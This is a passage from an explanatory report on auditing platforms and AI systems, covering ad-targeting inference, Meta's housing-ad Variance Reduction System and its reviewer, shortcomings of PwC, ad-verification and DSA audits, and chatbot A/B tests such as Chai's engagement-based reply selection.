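Gkiouzepi, Andreou and colleagues, in *Collaborative Ad Transparency*, tried to work out an advertiser's targeting from the people who got the ad. They recruited 420 Facebook users in Brazil, whose browser extension recorded their ads and the interests that Facebook had assigned to them. The researchers considered every pair of interests an advertiser might have chosen and calculated how well each pair explained the data:

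likelihood = pʳ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ

Here *n* is the number of volunteers who have both interests, *r* is the number who received the ad, and *p* is the chance that an eligible person receives it. If any recipient lacks one of the interests, the likelihood is zero.

Suppose ten volunteers receive an ad, and all ten like tennis, travel and cooking. In the whole group, 12 volunteers like both tennis and travel, while 60 like both tennis and cooking. If the advertiser had chosen tennis and cooking, 50 eligible volunteers would have missed the ad, and the ten who received it would all have happened to like travel. Tennis and travel is a much better guess. When *p*, the chance that an eligible volunteer receives the ad, is set to its best-fitting value for each pair, the likelihood is over two billion times higher for tennis and travel than for tennis and cooking.

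The researchers tested the method on ads they bought themselves, so they knew the true targeting. They correctly identified the targeting of 17 of the 45 campaigns that reached at least three volunteers. All 17 were among the 26 campaigns that reached ten or more volunteers, a success rate of 65%. But the researchers had aimed those 26 campaigns directly at the volunteers by uploading their email addresses. They failed to identify the targeting of any of the 16 campaigns aimed at a city, because too few volunteers received the ads. In simulations with 700 volunteers, average accuracy passed 75% for ads that reached at least 0.5% of the population.

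The formula assumes that everyone the advertiser targeted is equally likely to see the ad, which Ali and colleagues had shown to be false. If the platform shows a tennis ad mostly to people who travel, an auditor using the formula may conclude that the advertiser targeted travelers. The method therefore can't reliably separate the advertiser's choices from the platform's, though it could still help catch advertisers who target people in harmful ways.

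In *Sociotechnical Audits*, Lam, Pandit and colleagues studied how ad targeting affects people. They paid 244 participants to run a browser extension for two weeks and collected more than 500,000 ads. In the first week, the extension only recorded ads. In the second week, the researchers paired participants at random and swapped their ads, so each person saw ads targeted at their partner.

Participants' own ads did better on every measure, including clicks, recognition and how interesting people found them. But the stranger's ads scored higher after a week of exposure than before it. Lam and colleagues suggest that much of the advantage of targeting may come from repetition. That goes a bit further than the result supports. Familiarity clearly helped, but people's own ads still did better at the end, so it may explain only part of the gap.

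The swap let outsiders run limited tests on a platform's users without the platform's permission. They could measure how people responded to different ads, but not how the platform had chosen the original ads.

### What remained hidden

None of these methods identifies the metric that the delivery system maximizes. Meta names the factors in its auction, but a skewed audience could result from predicting clicks, predicting purchases or favoring ads that earn Meta more. Imana and colleagues saw the skew shrink when they changed the objective that the advertiser requests, but they could not see or change the platform's own objectives.

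Outsiders also can't determine the cause inside the system. Ali and colleagues established that software was analyzing the images, but they say they don't know how the classifier works. Its predictions might be accurate, or they might come from unrepresentative training data. An auditor would need to compare the model's predictions with users' actual responses to find out.

Auditors can also miss effects on groups they can't identify. The voter-record method works only for traits in a public record, and Ali and colleagues used it only for Black and white voters in one state. About 10% of their ads in those experiments went to people outside the chosen regions, whose race the researchers could not infer. There is no comparable public list of people with disabilities or people in debt, so an auditor can't build those audiences. Even so, ad buyers get a report on who saw each ad, whereas someone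 who tests a chatbot with prompts learns nothing about the answers other people get.

### Cost and legal exposure

Imana and colleagues spent close to $5,000 on ads and several months preparing, and they cite an earlier study of political ads that cost up to $13,000. Much of this money goes to the company under audit. Repeating such a study every time the delivery system changes would be expensive, so they suggest a discount for auditors. They note, however, that ordinary advertisers might pose as auditors to get it.

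Buying ads keeps researchers within the platform's rules, but collecting ads from volunteers may not. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University (NYU) who ran the Ad Observatory, a project that collected political ads through a browser extension. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, Facebook's Mike Clark (2021) said the extension scraped data in violation of Facebook's terms and gathered information about people who had not installed it. He added that Facebook had warned the researchers since the summer of 2020, and that it acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order", a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission.

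According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules*, the researchers replied that they took care not to collect names or friend lists and that thousands of people had installed the extension willingly. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* argues that the people who had not consented were advertisers, whose ads were already public.

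The FTC rejected the legal part of Facebook's explanation within days. Samuel Levine, acting head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order "does not bar Facebook from creating exceptions for good-faith research" (Levine (2021), in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*). Levine noted that Facebook had by then acknowledged that the order did not require the suspension. Browser extensions do raise privacy concerns, because they can record more than their users realize, but Facebook chose to shut the project down when it could have made an exception.

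Clark also pointed out that Facebook had offered the researchers a more comprehensive set of targeting data, which they declined. A 2021 U.S. Senate letter to the company cited reports that this data covered only the three months before the November 2020 election and left out ads seen by fewer than 100 people.

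## What happened when an outside reviewer was put over Meta's ad delivery?

In 2022 Meta agreed to change how it delivers housing ads in the United States and to let an outside reviewer check the results. Governments rarely set numerical limits on a live optimization loop, so the case is useful for thinking about audits. Two groups with very different access have since examined the change. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked figures that Meta supplied, and academic researchers bought ads to see what the change did.

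The dispute began over ad targeting in 2016, when ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans from their audiences. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint in 2018 that also covered ad delivery, and the Justice Department sued in June 2022. According to the department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement*, this was its first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing.

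Meta settled the same day and denied wrongdoing. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act, and stopped offering housing advertisers a tool for finding people who resemble their customers. It also promised to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would make the audience that sees a housing ad more closely resemble the audience eligible to see it.

### How the system steers an ad

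The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines an ad's eligible audience as everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has received at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. For each demographic group, Meta then calculates two ratios:

eligible ratio = the group's impressions from all ads in the past 30 days / the whole eligible audience's impressions from all ads in that time

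delivery ratio = this ad's impressions shown to the group / all of this ad's impressions

The eligible ratio gives more weight to people who see more ads. If 100 men each saw 200 ads last month and 100 women each saw 300, the eligible ratio for women is 60%, although they make up half the audience.

The gap between the two ratios is what the settlement calls variance (it has nothing to do with the variance in statistics textbooks):

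variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose the eligible audience is 50% men and 50% women, but 40% of the impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, so a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to close the gap. Meta calculates variance separately for gender, which it takes from users' profiles, and for race, which it estimates from surnames and ZIP codes.

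According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the VRS periodically measures an ad's variance while the ad is running. A machine learning module then applies a multiplier to raise or lower the ad's bid for each user, aiming to show it to more people in groups that have seen too little of it. The module uses the latest variance figure and a numerical summary of the user, but doesn't receive anyone's gender or race.

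The invented lumber ad from the auction example shows how much a multiplier might do. It won 750 of 1,000 auctions for men and 250 of 1,000 for women, a variance of 0.25 if men and women have equal eligible ratios. Raising the bid for women by 40% would increase the ad's total value for them from 2.0 to 2.6 cents. If the advertiser's budget could cover the extra wins, the ad would then win 750 auctions for women too, and its variance would fall to zero.

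Meta did not have to bring every ad within a limit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023), a letter to the court, sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is no more than 10% or 5%. The targets rose in stages during 2023. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the final targets and Meta's results were:

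| Variance | Final target | January–April 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, within 10% | 91.7% | 89.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, within 5% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 81.0% | 77.2% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 61.0% | 56.7% | 68.8% |

The early results were below the final targets but above the lower targets that applied at the time. A second set of targets, about one to six points lower, covered all ads with at least 300 impressions.

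### What Guidehouse could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees, with the Justice Department's consent. The settlement ruled out any reviewer that either side had already engaged in the matter. It also gave the reviewer a right to information "necessary to verify compliance" with the targets, and disputes over what was necessary could go to court. If Meta missed the targets for two periods in a row, the department could start a dispute process against it. These powers were fairly strong, but the reviewer only had to say whether Meta had hit its coverage targets.

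Every four months Meta sent Guidehouse a file with one row per housing ad. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) shows that each row contained a scrambled ad identifier, the dates, the eligible audience's impressions by group, the ad's own impressions by group, and the variance Meta had calculated. Guidehouse recalculated each ad's variance and then the coverage. Its coverage figures matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point on every target, both in that first report and in the fifth, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

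This agreement is to be expected, since both parties applied the same formula to the same numbers. Suppose an ad's eligible audience was 50% men and the audience that saw it was 70% men, but Meta's file listed 55%. Guidehouse would calculate a variance of 0.05, agree with Meta and count the ad as a success, when the true variance was 0.20. There is no evidence that Meta misreported anything. But Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal systems and, as Imana and colleagues point out, ran no ads of its own, so it had little chance of noticing if the inputs were wrong.

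Guidehouse did more than redo the calculations. Data on individual users were "not available", partly because Meta keeps an ad's full eligible audience only briefly before sampling it. Guidehouse therefore created synthetic users, using names and ZIP codes from the US census, and had Meta run them through its process. For the fifth report, it supplied almost 10 million synthetic users a day. Meta's counts for each racial group came within about 0.02% of Guidehouse's. This is decent evidence that Meta's method works as described, at least on invented data. Guidehouse still had to trust that Meta processed the real impressions in the same way.

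Results on the synthetic data could also change substantially with the threshold used to assign race. Meta assigns a user to a racial group if the estimated probability is at least 50%. When Guidehouse raised this threshold to 60% in its first report, the share of synthetic ads within 10% variance fell from 96.0% to 59.5%. In the fifth report, a similar comparison changed coverage by only about two percentage points, perhaps because the first dataset contained only about 10,000 people. Guidehouse accepted the 50% threshold as standard practice.

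Meta's file had no cost data and no comparison group of ads run without the VRS. Guidehouse could therefore confirm that 95.1% of ads met a target, but it could not determine how many would have met it anyway or what the improvement cost advertisers.

### Gaps in the terms

Imana and colleagues identify three ways in which Meta could meet the targets without doing much for people looking for a home.

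The formula counts impressions instead of people. If an ad reaches 100 men once each and one woman 100 times, each gender has received half the impressions. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the variance is zero, although 99% of the people who saw the ad are men. The researchers recommend counting how many different people in each group an ad reaches.

Coverage also treats every ad above the minimum as equal, so an ad with a thousand impressions counts as much as one with a million. Meta could meet its targets on small campaigns and leave out the largest ones. The researchers estimated how much this might matter using a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads from Meta's Ad Library, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The 81.0% target for race lets Meta leave out 19% of ads. In the sample, the largest 19% would account for 78.9% of impressions.

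The researchers calculated what the terms permit, and they don't claim that Meta did it. The published results are mild evidence against it. In the fifth report, ads with more than 1,000 impressions had higher coverage than the wider group with at least 300 (95.1% against 93.7% for gender), so Meta was not favoring only the very smallest ads. It might still have neglected the very largest. Guidehouse could have checked this without further access, because its file listed each ad's impressions and variance.

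Finally, Meta could make delivery equal by reducing everyone's access, which the researchers call leveling down. In the lumber example, the VRS could leave the bid for women unchanged and cut the bid for men by 20%. The ad's total value for men would fall from 2.5 to 2.1 cents, so it would win only 250 auctions for men, the same number as for women. The variance would be zero, as it was after raising the bid for women, so both changes would meet the targets equally well, even though this one would show the ad 500 times instead of 1,500.

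### Buying ads to test the system

To find out what the VRS did in practice, Imana and colleagues needed to run the same ad with and without it. Meta applies the VRS to any ad that the advertiser declares to be about housing. Running a real housing ad without the declaration would break Meta's rules, so the researchers took six ads that had nothing to do with housing and declared one copy of each as a housing ad. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

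Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. As in earlier paired-ad experiments, the researchers built audiences from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. The two copies went to separate random audiences so they would not bid against each other. The researchers ran six ads separately for race and gender, and repeated each run three times, for a total of 36 pairs.

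The VRS greatly reduced variance for race. Variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without it and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 where it fell below 5%. Variance for gender had less room to fall, since it was already under 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the VRS.

The researchers couldn't see the eligible ratios that Meta used, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that ran with the VRS. This makes the figures less reliable, because those ads were bound to look close to a baseline calculated from their own results. However, Meta also reports roughly how many people on an uploaded list it can match to accounts, and those counts implied an audience that was 43% Black, close to the 42% estimate. The finding on race therefore looks sound, although the exact variances are uncertain.

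The VRS also made the ads more expensive. On average, ads that ran with it reached 9.82% fewer people, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. Because the budget was fixed, both figures measure the same effect. In four of the six pairs for the hair-product ad, which Meta tended to show to Black women when the VRS was off, both of the groups compared saw less of the ad with the VRS on, so leveling down does occur in practice. The VRS may not be the only cause of the higher costs, since a housing declaration might change delivery in other ways that outsiders can't see, and rival advertisers may have bid differently for the two audiences. Still, costs rose in most of the pairs, and Guidehouse had no data that could have shown the increase.

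Meta has voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, for which it has no agreed targets and no reviewer. The researchers declared the hair-product ad under each category in turn, with three runs per category:

| How the ad was declared | Share of impressions going to Black users |
|---|---|
| No declaration (VRS off) | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The system seems to have been much weaker where nobody had set a target. The evidence comes from a single ad unrelated to jobs or loans, so the test would be worth repeating with other ads.

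The researchers also tested a simpler way to balance an audience. They ran four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used the VRS. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the four campaigns reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. They conclude that the higher costs come from Meta's design and that fairness doesn't require them.

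That conclusion holds for these test ads, but the method would be harder to use at scale because most advertisers don't know the race of the people they are trying to reach. The researchers suggest that Meta could estimate it, as it already does for the VRS. But Meta currently uses those estimates only to measure totals and does not store them for individual users. To split a budget, it would probably have to sort people by estimated race before showing them an ad, which many users might like even less than the original problem. The researchers offer the method as a sign that better options exist, not as a finished solution.

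### Meta's account, and whether the settlement is still in force

Meta presents the VRS as a joint project with the government. In a blog post quoted in RISMedia's *DOJ Reaches Settlement With Facebook Parent Over Alleged Fair Housing Violation* (2022), the company called it "a novel use of machine learning technology" and said it had worked on it with HUD for more than a year, partly in response to feedback from civil rights groups. When the VRS launched in January 2023, Meta's vice president of civil rights, Roy Austin Jr., said it would "help advance the equitable distribution of ads", according to TipRanks' *Meta Platforms issues update on ads fairness efforts*.

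The settlement achieved a good deal on its own terms. Meta changed a live delivery system, accepted numerical targets, and beat them. Independent researchers later found that the change greatly reduced racial skew in ads declared as housing. Ali and colleagues had documented that kind of skew in 2019, and an ad archive or a better explanation of each ad would not have removed it.

The four-year term ended on June 27, 2026. There has been no public sign of an extension, so the settlement has presumably lapsed, along with Meta's duty under it to run the VRS, meet the targets and pay for a reviewer. The Fair Housing Act still applies. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse. The last one covers the period to August 2024, so the page has no report for the final 22 months of the term.

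It is unclear whether Meta still uses the VRS on housing ads. Outsiders could probably find out by repeating the paired test, if Meta still lets advertisers declare that an ad is for housing. At $20 per ad, all 36 pairs would cost $1,440.

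## Why have other third-party audits of platforms missed what mattered?

Guidehouse recalculated Meta's figures correctly but could not check the data behind them. Other outside reviewers, with different clients, powers and tasks, also overlooked serious problems on the platforms they examined. They failed for different reasons, so a remedy for one failure may not fix another. For example, paying auditors from public funds would not help them check data that only the company can see.

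### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012 the FTC ordered Facebook to hire an outside firm every two years to assess how well it protected users' privacy. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, and the FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process, according to the Daily Herald. PwC concluded in its 2013, 2015 and 2017 reports that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness".

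Between 2014 and 2016, the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica harvested the data of as many as 87 million Facebook users. The privacy group EPIC points out that PwC's assessments covered those years. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* reports that Facebook had known about the harvesting since 2015. According to Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook*, it is unclear whether Facebook told PwC.

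The wording of the 2017 opinion helps explain how PwC could miss something so large. PwC based it on "the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion", meaning that Facebook described its own controls and PwC checked whether they worked. If the description included no control for finding out what app developers did with data once they had it, PwC could find every listed control working while the data leaked. The FTC (2019) later imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook, alleging gaps of roughly this kind. It alleged that many users did not know that apps their friends had downloaded could obtain their information, and that Facebook had done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules.

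PwC did raise one problem early. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* describes a caveat in the 2013 assessment about makers of phones and other devices, some of which could retrieve data even from users' friends who believed they had barred such sharing. PwC still gave Facebook a favorable verdict. MLex comments that if device makers turn out to have misused the data, the FTC can't claim that nobody warned it.

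Outsiders had little chance to follow up on such caveats. EPIC (2018) had to file a public records request to get the 2017 assessment, and the FTC released it with parts blacked out. PwC changed its verdict only in June 2019, when the FTC was already investigating Facebook. PwC could not complete that year's assessment, but wrote that it would have judged the controls not effective enough, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*.

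### Ad verification

Advertisers hire verification firms to check that people, not bots, see their ads. The advertisers want the bots caught, so these audits should avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays for its own assessment.

In March 2025 the research firm Adalytics reported that ads from large brands and government agencies went to bots running openly in data centers. The US Navy's ads reached such bots even though the ads' code referred to a bot-avoidance service from DoubleVerify, one of the largest ad verification firms. Over several years, Google served bots thousands of ads for healthcare.gov, the US government's health insurance site.

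Many of these bots appear on lists that the ad industry maintains, as AdExchanger's *Adalytics* explains, and industry sources told AdExchanger that this kind of bot is among the easiest to spot. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who reviewed the findings, also described the bots as easy to tell from people. PPC Land adds that verification firms sometimes identified a visitor as a bot, but the ad was served anyway. Better detection would not have helped in those cases, because nobody acted on the result.

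DoubleVerify's *Response to Adalytics’ March 28 GIVT Report* objects that Adalytics misrepresented how verification firms handle bot traffic. According to MediaNews4U, the company says it follows the standards of two industry bodies, the Media Rating Council and the Trustworthy Accountability Group. It also disputes the claim that advertisers paid for the ads. A record of an ad reaching a bot proves that no filter stopped it, but not that the advertiser's final bill included it. Adalytics also worked from a sample of bot visits, which can't establish what share of all ads goes to bots.

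Still, Adalytics could catch these errors because it had cases with a known answer. Any ad served to a program that identifies itself as a bot is a mistake. A privacy assessor could similarly test a social network by building an app and seeing how much data about users' friends it can collect. That would reveal a leak even if the company's list of controls didn't mention it.

### Yearly audits under the DSA

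Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year. Each company hires and pays its own auditor, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) notes. On paper, auditors have strong rights and face strict rules. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, explains that a platform must give them the necessary access to its data and premises. Auditors can't charge a fee that depends on the result, audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or have sold it other services in the previous year.

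Platforms published the first 19 audits in late 2024. Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of them, as Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. The auditors went through the law duty by duty. These are some of the results in Zornetta's tally, with totals for all 19 services:

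| Service | Compliant | Partly compliant | Not compliant | No verdict, under investigation | No verdict, inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | 40 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Booking.com | 33 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 30 |
| Facebook | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| TikTok | 53 | 11 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| X | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| All 19 services | 1,063 | 93 | 39 | 53 | 57 |

Auditors gave no verdict on 110 of the 1,305 duties that applied, or about 8%. These gaps matter because nearly half of them were in areas the European Commission was already investigating. EY gave no verdict on Facebook's duties to assess and reduce risks to society, to protect minors and to give researchers access to data. KPMG gave no verdict on TikTok's ad library, and the Commission later obtained binding commitments on it.

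EY said it did not have enough information to form an opinion because the Commission's investigation might produce contrary evidence. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip duties for this reason, and points out that EY also described Facebook as fully cooperative. According to Albert, an accounting trade group had advised its members to withhold opinions in many such cases, probably because they feared liability if the Commission later disagreed. That worry is understandable, but auditors can report what they found and add that the Commission may know more, which is much more useful than saying nothing.

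The auditors were also reluctant to judge algorithms. In its YouTube audit, EY declined to give an opinion or "any form of assurance" about how the company designs, runs and monitors its algorithms. Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's audit of TikTok, Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn and EY's other audits. EY did compare YouTube's documentation and code with its public list of the main factors behind recommendations. That comparison can show whether the list is accurate, but not how the recommendations affect users.

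When auditors did give an opinion, they often measured the company against its own definitions. EY's contract with Meta ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation". The DSA requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" way, which Facebook defines as within 72 hours. EY could confirm that Facebook met this deadline without deciding whether it was short enough. The DSA also bans ads based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, report that for Meta's platforms EY took this to mean the age that users state, so the test misses children who claim to be adults. For YouTube, EY wrote that it had validated the sorting of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but published no accuracy figure.

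Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the audits, and the confidential annexes may contain more detail. Even so, the results show the lack of common standards. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors checked the tool that creators use to declare commercial posts. The auditors seem to have understood the duty in different ways, but all eight platforms passed. ÖIAT later found the resulting archives practically unusable.

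More direct testing would help. Holznagel notes that campaigners had criticized Facebook's option for a feed without profiling because the setting does not persist, and that EY did not mention this flaw. An auditor who used the app for a few days with that option on would probably have noticed. Solarova and colleagues propose automated accounts that behave like users for days or weeks, though they concede that current versions are artificial and that their results are hard to replicate. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, recommend that auditors check samples of content. They add that samples taken after moderation leave out whatever the platform has removed, so auditors may also need samples from before moderation.

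Platforms have just published the third round of reports. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and their outlet has built an AI tool for searching them. The audits will soon matter for AI assistants too, because in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, which brings it under Article 37 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

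### How much does it matter who pays?

X's audits offer the clearest evidence that a company's control over the choice of auditor can weaken an audit. X's first auditor, FTI, was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce risks to society, and it did so even though the Commission was investigating X on the same points. According to Albert, X cited the investigation as its reason for not carrying out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO, which withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating.

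X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and the law does not require a company to keep its auditor. But other auditors can see that the critical one was replaced. The rule against fees that depend on the audit's result does not cover this risk, because an auditor can be paid in full this year and still lose next year's contract.

Payment does not explain every failure, however. FTI also concluded that X was giving researchers the access to public data that the law requires. The Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary view, and in December 2025 it fined X partly for this failure. FTI was willing to criticize its client, since it found X non-compliant on nine other duties. Zornetta cites a better explanation, that FTI relied on its review of X's internal processes. An auditor could have tested the claim from outside by applying for the data as a researcher. Changing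 who paid FTI would not have corrected this error, just as the verification firms missed bots even though their clients were advertisers.

Missing standards can also produce inconsistent verdicts without any pressure from the client. In the first round, Holistic AI found Wikipedia compliant with all 77 duties that applied. Wikipedia kept its auditor, yet in the second round it had the highest share of negative opinions of any service, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). A change that abrupt more likely reflects a change in how the auditor judged Wikipedia than a decline in Wikipedia's compliance. KPMG's counting method may exaggerate the change because, for Wikipedia, it applies the auditor's verdict on a whole article of the law to every duty in that article.

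### Systems that change during the audit

TikTok lets users adjust its recommendations. KPMG, its auditor, could not establish whether these controls worked throughout the audit period because it could not get enough evidence to assess all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems. Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while YouTube received positive ones despite similar difficulties. EY, YouTube's auditor, had compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, which is a reasonable test but only covers the version running at the time.

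The same problem affected an experiment on Facebook's news feed during the 2020 US election. This was academic research, not a compliance audit, but it also depended on Meta's cooperation and data. From September 24 to December 23, Guess and others gave a random group of users a feed in reverse chronological order and compared it with the usual feed, which Meta's algorithm ranks. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. The researchers concluded that social media algorithms "may not be the root cause" of trends such as growing political polarization.

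Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment to limit misinformation about voter fraud. The comparison group's feed was therefore temporarily stricter than usual. The published study did not report these changes. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta data set to track views of more than a thousand news sources. Untrustworthy sources' share of views fell by about 24% in the period starting on November 3, when the changes may have been in force.

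A rough calculation shows how much this could change the original result. Suppose the algorithmic feed contained 59 untrustworthy items for every 100 in the chronological feed, and the emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's number by 24% from November 3 onward, a little over half of the experiment. Without the changes, the algorithmic feed would have averaged about 68 items, so the ordinary algorithm would have reduced untrustworthy content by about 32% instead of 41%. On these assumptions, the emergency changes exaggerated the effect, but most of it came from the ordinary algorithm.

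The true correction could be larger or smaller, because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the drop. Guess and others had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. *Science*, which published the study, responded to the criticism with an editorial warning that Meta's emergency measures may have swayed the study's conclusions. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reproduces a news report on the editorial.

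News reports and a congressional investigation had already described the emergency measures, so outsiders could discover the overlap without inside access. In a statement quoted by Courthouse News, Bagchi said that alarm bells rang when the team realized the experiment had coincided with a short-term change to the algorithm. But the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public, so outsiders can't correct the result properly. With a dated list, researchers could at least analyze the weeks before the changes separately.

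The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which kept them from adjusting their analysis to suit the results, but platforms do not have to register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows it is being studied could change its algorithm to look better. They offer no evidence that Meta did this, and the election is enough to explain the emergency measures. Still, a change to the algorithm distorts an auditor's comparison just as much whatever the company's reason for making it.

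### What the auditors got companies to fix

The DSA audits have had some success. A platform that receives a negative opinion must take corrective measures and report on them publicly, and the second round suggests that many platforms did. KPMG compared the two rounds and found that negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% of the total. (It classifies the opinions differently from Zornetta, so these figures don't match the table above.)

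The law requires platforms to disclose the main factors behind their recommendations, and the largest platforms must also offer at least one option that does not use profiling. In the first round, between 13% and 25% of audit opinions on these rules were negative, depending on the rule, and in the second round none were. KPMG reports that platforms now disclose the main factors and that most offer an option without profiling. Platforms also improved the notices they send to users when they restrict a post or an account. Negative opinions on the basic duty to give reasons for these restrictions fell from 26% to 5%.

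The auditors can't take all the credit, because the Commission was questioning platforms about recommender systems at the same time. KPMG also sells these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work. But some auditors recorded problems that the platform fixed before the audit period ended, which is more direct evidence that their work prompted corrections.

These successes mostly involve things an auditor can look at, such as a notice, a setting or a list of factors. But KPMG finds that many platforms say too little about how much weight each factor carries. It also reports that negative opinions on ad libraries fell from roughly 63% to 19%, but a few months later ÖIAT found serious gaps in TikTok's and Google's libraries.

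## How do AI companies test and tune models on their users?

Nobody outside the AI companies has a full list of the tests they run on users. Most public information comes from the companies' papers, engineering posts and announcements, and the press has covered a few tests that users noticed. The papers are the most useful because they describe the versions tested, the metrics and the results in enough detail to criticize. Announcements tend to give a conclusion without the numbers.

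OpenAI, at least, tests on a large scale. In September 2025 it announced that it was buying Statsig, whose software runs A/B tests and feature flags (switches that turn a feature on for only some users). Statsig had 150 employees, and the price was $1.1 billion in stock, according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI Buys Statsig for $1.1B, Names Raji CTO of Applications*. OpenAI credited Statsig with "a central role in how we ship and learn quickly" in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*.

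Tools like these let a company vary almost anything about an assistant, including the model, its tone, what it remembers, how readily it refuses, which follow-up questions it suggests, and the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message). This is an inference from what the tools can do, and the documented cases cover fewer features.

### Chai's search for engaging replies

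The most detailed account is also one of the oldest. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe tests at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The language model behind them was tiny by today's standards. Chai left it unchanged and added a second model to choose among its replies:

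1. The researchers labeled millions of past replies automatically. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user kept chatting afterwards. In another, it counted if the user did not press the button that requests a different reply.
2. They trained a small model to predict whether a new reply would count as engaging.
3. For each message, the chatbot generated four replies, the small model scored them, and the user saw only the one with the highest score.

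If the four replies scored 0.55, 0.62, 0.71 and 0.80, the user would see only the one that scored 0.80 and wouldn't know the others existed. An auditor who inspected only the language model would miss this selection step, although it affects every conversation.

Chai then ran a 30-day test on new users. It compared three versions of the selection model with a chatbot that had none:

| What the selection model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
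|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't request a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30.3% gain would raise a return rate of 10% to about 13%. The version that lengthened conversations most did the least for return visits. A company judging by conversation length would have released the first version, and one judging by return visits would have released the third. (The third version's lead over the second is within the margin of error.)

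The paper warrants some caution. The abstract gives the increase in conversation length as "up to 70%", but the largest gain in the results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot model. Some results still have an "X" where a number should be.

In another test, Chai delayed replies to find out how much speed mattered. One extra second shortened conversations by about 3%, and two seconds by about 6%. This was a fairly mild test, but a user could not have distinguished the delay from a slow server.

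Every metric in the paper measures engagement or users' immediate reactions to replies. Irvine and colleagues reason that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back. They don't report whether the extra conversation was good for people, which seems a serious omission in a study of an app that offers artificial friends.

### Coding assistants

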